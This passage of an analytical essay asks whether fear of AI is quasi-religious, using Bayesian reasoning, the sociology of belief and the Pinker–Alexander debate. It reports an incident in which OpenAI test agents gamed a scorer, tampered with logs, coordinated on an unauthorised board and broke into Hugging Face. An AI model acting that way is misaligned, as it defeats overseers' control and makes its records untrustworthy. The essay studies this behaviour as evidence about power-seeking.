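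### Earlier predictions of the end

A critic can argue from the track record of similar claims without appealing to psychology. In *The AI messiah*, an essay on the EA Forum, Briggs (2022) imagines a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that if people prepare, they will have heaven on earth, and if they don't, everyone will die. Briggs thinks that most arguments for large investments in alignment research have the same form. He gives such arguments almost no weight because people have made many claims like this, and all have so far been wrong. A survey of experts within the community would do little to persuade him, since earlier believers would also have agreed with one another.

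Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after *n* failures and no successes, as 1/(*n* + 2). After 200 failures, that is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

The rule applies only if the next prediction is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Most predictions on the list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and many of them interpret the same few texts, so they are not 200 independent attempts. Any such list must also consist entirely of failures, because nobody would survive a correct prediction to record it.

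Commenters on Briggs's essay mostly objected to his choice of comparison. One suggested three other warnings that would have sounded incredible: a physicist in 1942 saying that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 saying that a new disease could kill millions, and a scout in 1519 telling the Aztec emperor that strangers have landed on the coast. In the last example, the emperor recalls that his priests' prophecies have always been wrong. Briggs replied that he meant a narrower class, in which a godlike being is coming and will bring either paradise or destruction. Another commenter thought that the arrival of Europeans fitted even this description surprisingly well, at least as regards destruction.

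There is no rule for choosing the right class. Briggs's class includes a promise of heaven, which fits Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky. It fits the 2025 case for a ban less well, because the only reward there is that ordinary life continues.

Another reply concerns how much to rely on such comparisons. People who have heard many persuasive arguments for false conclusions learn to distrust persuasive arguments, and a commenter who works on AI safety agreed that this is often wise. Taken to an extreme, this distrust becomes what rationalists call modest epistemology, the view that people should not trust their own reasoning over that of others whose beliefs look similar from outside. The commenter joked that a consistent follower of this view would see a one-in-three chance that they were asleep, and would assign each religion a probability in proportion to its membership.

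That is a good objection to extreme modesty. But the commenter then had to explain why people who fear AI may trust their own reasoning when earlier believers should not have trusted theirs. The commenter answered that the community thinks more carefully than most, but members of many religions would say the same about themselves. The community's forecasting record supports this answer a little, since outsiders can check it, but most of its forecasts are about how fast AI improves.

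Physicists once assessed a prediction of the end of the world without relying on past prophecies. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The worry was legitimate, because two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could be confident in the result because they understood the relevant laws fairly well.

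Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for AI, which is a fair reason to give past predictions some weight. It is also why Cegłowski, a critic of the argument for AI risk, went through the argument's premises one by one.

### How much a religious style should count

*The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an undergraduate essay on the EA Forum, states the problem unusually clearly. Its writer is 95% sure that predictions about AI parallel religious narratives and that this should make the predictions less credible, but does not know how much less. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what that amount depends on.

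Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the concern about AI is sound. Suppose also that an apocalyptic style appears in 40% of sound alarms and 60% of unsound ones. All three numbers are made up. Out of 1,000 such alarms, 200 would be sound, and 80 of those would have the style. Of the 800 unsound alarms, 480 would have it. So 80 of the 560 alarms with the style would be sound, and a reader who notices the style should lower the chance that the concern is sound from 20% to about 14%.

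The reader's starting probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the ratio of the two rates, 40/60, gives odds of 1 to 6. The size of the change in odds depends only on this ratio, as the table shows for the same starting point.

| Sound alarms with the style | Unsound alarms with the style | Chance that the concern is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 40% | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
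| 80% | 60% | 25% |

Nobody has measured either rate. A critic who treats the religious style as nearly decisive evidence against a warning is assuming something like the top row, where sound warnings very rarely resemble prophecy. That may be roughly right for alarms in general, since most real dangers, such as lead in petrol, do not threaten to end the world. But warnings of human extinction can hardly avoid an apocalyptic tone, whether or not they are sound. Among those warnings the two rates are probably close together, so the style is very weak evidence about whether they are sound.

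Blind scoring of old alarms could show how often they fit the religious pattern, but deciding which alarms were sound would be harder. People still argue about whether the millennium bug was a false alarm or a real problem that programmers fixed in time.

A critic might add more features, such as a founder, a canon, a ritual and a special vocabulary. Five features with a ratio of 2/3 each would lower the chance to about 3% if they were independent. But they aren't independent, because a group that meets often and reads the same books will tend to acquire all of them. Treating them as separate evidence would count much of the same evidence several times.

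Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of answering complicated questions with made-up numbers. His complaint applies to the 20% here as much as to anyone's p(doom). The example still helps identify which facts would make the religious comparison strong evidence, and none of the critics has supplied those facts.

### Scholars who leave truth aside

Sociologists' methods for studying belief are a poor source for those missing facts, because several are designed to leave aside whether a belief is true. David Bloor, a sociologist of science, argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs, a principle he called symmetry. Earlier scholars often used social causes such as class or ambition to explain scientific errors, and thought that successful theories needed no explanation beyond the evidence. Bloor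 wanted sociologists to look for social causes of both.

Under this principle, evidence that friendship, funding and status helped to spread the fear of AI cannot show that the fear is mistaken, since a sociologist would expect to find such causes behind a correct belief too. Bloor also held that his approach must apply to sociology itself. A study of why the cult comparison became popular in autumn 2026 would not show whether the comparison was accurate.

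Peter Berger, a sociologist of religion, took a similar position in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967). He treated religion as something people make, and in his research he set aside the question of whether God exists. Berger, who was a Christian, called this "methodological atheism" and added an appendix to explain that it did not imply actual atheism. Geraci's neutrality about whether predictions of superhuman AI are accurate belongs to the same tradition.

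A critic can still use findings from such research in a debunking argument, but has to add the claim that the causes of the beliefs do not track the truth, and defend it with evidence from outside that research.

A writer can also call these beliefs religious without concluding that they are false. In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, Isaac Barnes May, a legal scholar with a doctorate in religious studies, applies a test that an American judge proposed in a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation. The judge asked whether a belief system deals with ultimate concerns, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as ceremonies or clergy. May finds that effective altruism and rationalism meet the first two criteria and have some of the outward signs, including a pledge to give away 10% of one's income, the same share as a Christian tithe. He concludes that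 policymakers should listen to these groups as they listen to Quakers on war or Catholics on medical ethics, without letting them dominate.

May draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, that citizens should justify laws with reasons others can share. This is a good standard for policy, and most of the case for AI risk meets it. An atheist, a Quaker or an engineer at a rival company can investigate whether training can give a machine the wrong goals, whereas a Quaker who opposes a war on religious grounds relies on a belief that other citizens may reject. May's advice to consult a wider range of people is sensible whether or not anyone's beliefs count as religious.

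### A creed for the optimists

People who want AI to advance as fast as possible fit the religious frame at least as well. In his 2023 Economist essay *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell describes a schism between two cults that grew out of science fiction, one that worships progress and another that is terrified of godlike machines.

His main example of the first is Marc Andreessen, who complained that June that an AI-risk "cult" was holding back a wonderful future. In October Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Farrell calls it a Nicene creed, after the fourth-century statement of Christian belief, and counts 113 uses of "we believe". The manifesto lists "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and Andreessen describes efforts to slow AI down as tantamount to murder. The first saint on the list is the online persona of a former Google engineer who claims to have founded effective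 accelerationism. Farrell quotes that movement's description of itself as a "meta-religion".

A manifesto is meant to declare beliefs, which partly explains the repetition. Still, anyone who treats creeds, saints and talk of a glorious future as signs of error would have to reject Andreessen's optimism too. He also has money in the industry, which a critic could easily use to explain away his views.

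Both camps could be wrong. AI might be neither a saviour nor a destroyer, and Farrell seems to lean towards that view. He mainly objects that the quarrel pushes practical questions aside, and he wants more people to have a say in how companies and governments use AI. But comparing the camps to religions cannot help anyone choose between speeding up AI development and slowing it down, and someone who applies the comparison only to opponents has already chosen a side on other grounds.

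### Whether the claim about power is a dogma

Premise 3, that most goals make power and self-preservation useful, can be given a religious reading or tested in the ordinary way. A critic who calls it an article of faith and compares the power-seeking machine to a jealous god or a demon has not provided a way to find out whether machines behave like that.

The theoretical argument for the premise is quite simple. Suppose a robot at a fork in a corridor can go left, where someone switches it off, or right, where it can continue to any one of three rooms. If each of the four outcomes is assigned a random value, there is a three in four chance that the most valuable one lies to the right. A robot that always chooses the best outcome will therefore usually avoid the off switch, even though survival is not one of its goals. In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general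 results of this kind.

Such proofs are limited because they concern perfect planners with randomly chosen goals, whereas developers train imperfect systems and try to shape those systems' goals. Keeping three rooms available is also very different from overpowering humanity. People on LessWrong argue about this openly. In *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, one participant said the idea so far lacked a strong theoretical or empirical basis. Another replied that more resources help agents reach their goals with more certainty, so the burden of proof lies on those who see no risk. Resources are useful, but that doesn't establish that a trained system will seek them.

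Much better evidence came in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws, and had put each one in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices trying to find out why the agents did this. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI-safety group Redwood Research.

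According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of the report. The account also puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

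This supports an important part of premise 3. The agents were assigned only to do well on a test, but in pursuing that goal they sought information, access to other computers, help from one another and control over the records of their actions. Nobody had asked them to seek these things, and we need not suppose that they wanted power for its own sake.

The incident does not show that the agents had lasting goals beyond the test, or that they wanted to survive. Training that rewards high scores could produce a strong habit of chasing scores without any wider ambition. The agents' task was hacking, which also made a break-in more likely than usual. An accounting agent that broke into another company's computers to finish a spreadsheet would be stronger evidence. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, and the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents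 behavior reasoning* quotes one that refused to participate because it judged another agent's uploads to Hugging Face malicious. So present systems, at least, do not always take the steps that would help them reach a goal.

The evidence has weaknesses too. A commenter in the same discussion criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms of access and then taking credit for an independent investigation. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the transcripts are not a fully reliable record of what the agents did. METR and Redwood both belong to the AI-safety field, so a sceptic may suspect that they found what they expected. But OpenAI published its own technical report on the break-in, so the claim that it happened does not depend on METR and Redwood.

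People read the incident very differently. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. Six weeks later, Jerry Kaplan was still arguing that the doomers are wrong, in the Quillette interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). Mowshowitz is right that people had predicted this general kind of behaviour years earlier, but the prediction that machines will use such means to overpower humanity remains untested.

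Further tests could help distinguish between the possible explanations. Developers could give agents ordinary office tasks in which extra access would help but is forbidden, and compare systems trained with and without strong rewards for high scores. They could also check whether an agent keeps gathering access after its task ends. If it never does, premise 3 would look much weaker as a claim about lasting goals.

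### Pinker and Alexander on the premises

The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in autumn 2026 contains both personal criticism and criticism of the premises. Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling it a spectator sport. He denied calling Alexander names and wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person", but he still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

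Pinker had been less careful about this distinction three years earlier. In a comment that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced, he wrote that people worried about AI extinction share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Membership is not evidence about AI. He described the habit as starting from a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious assumption after another to form a long chain of reasoning. That is a real criticism, because each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely.

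Some people who fear AI have tried to answer Pinker's objection by writing down the steps of their argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith first estimated a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. Both figures are far below Yudkowsky's estimate, so the chain of premises does weaken the conclusion, as Pinker expected, but not enough to make the risk negligible.

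In his open letter, Pinker objected first to the idea of intelligence behind premise 1. He thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extended from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it is limited by what anyone can learn from observation and experiment.

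Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and later models will be more intelligent still. He quoted Pinker's doubts about progress from 2019, 2022 and 2023, which newer models had overtaken each time. The models that are best at translating also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in each task, as one would expect if a general ability lies behind these skills. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this near the human level.

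Alexander's argument is much stronger here, but Pinker's point about observation still holds, and it bears on premise 4. A machine can prove a theorem by thinking, but it cannot learn how an untested weapon or an unfamiliar army will behave without collecting data, and experiments take time. Someone who fears AI can answer that millions of fast copies could run many experiments at once and learn from data people already have. Neither side knows how much the need to collect data would slow a machine down.

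Pinker has also long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and he raised the question again in a November podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). Commenters on an earlier debate, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, thought he was accusing people of projecting a human "will to power" onto software, and suggested that he might not have read the argument. According to that argument, a machine can seek power without an innate desire for it, because power is useful for almost any goal. The OpenAI agents had no evolutionary history of fighting for dominance, yet they broke into other people's computers.

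Pinker had made a better objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. The usual reply is that a machine can understand an intention without being motivated by it. The July incident is some evidence for this reply, since at least one agent recognised the uploads as malicious while hundreds of others joined in. It cannot show that developers will fail to fix this in later systems.

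Their last disagreement concerns numbers. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which would make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). He is right that they are not based on a count of past cases, but a person who has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is. Robbins also points out that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. On a ban, Alexander is therefore closer to Pinker than to Yudkowsky.
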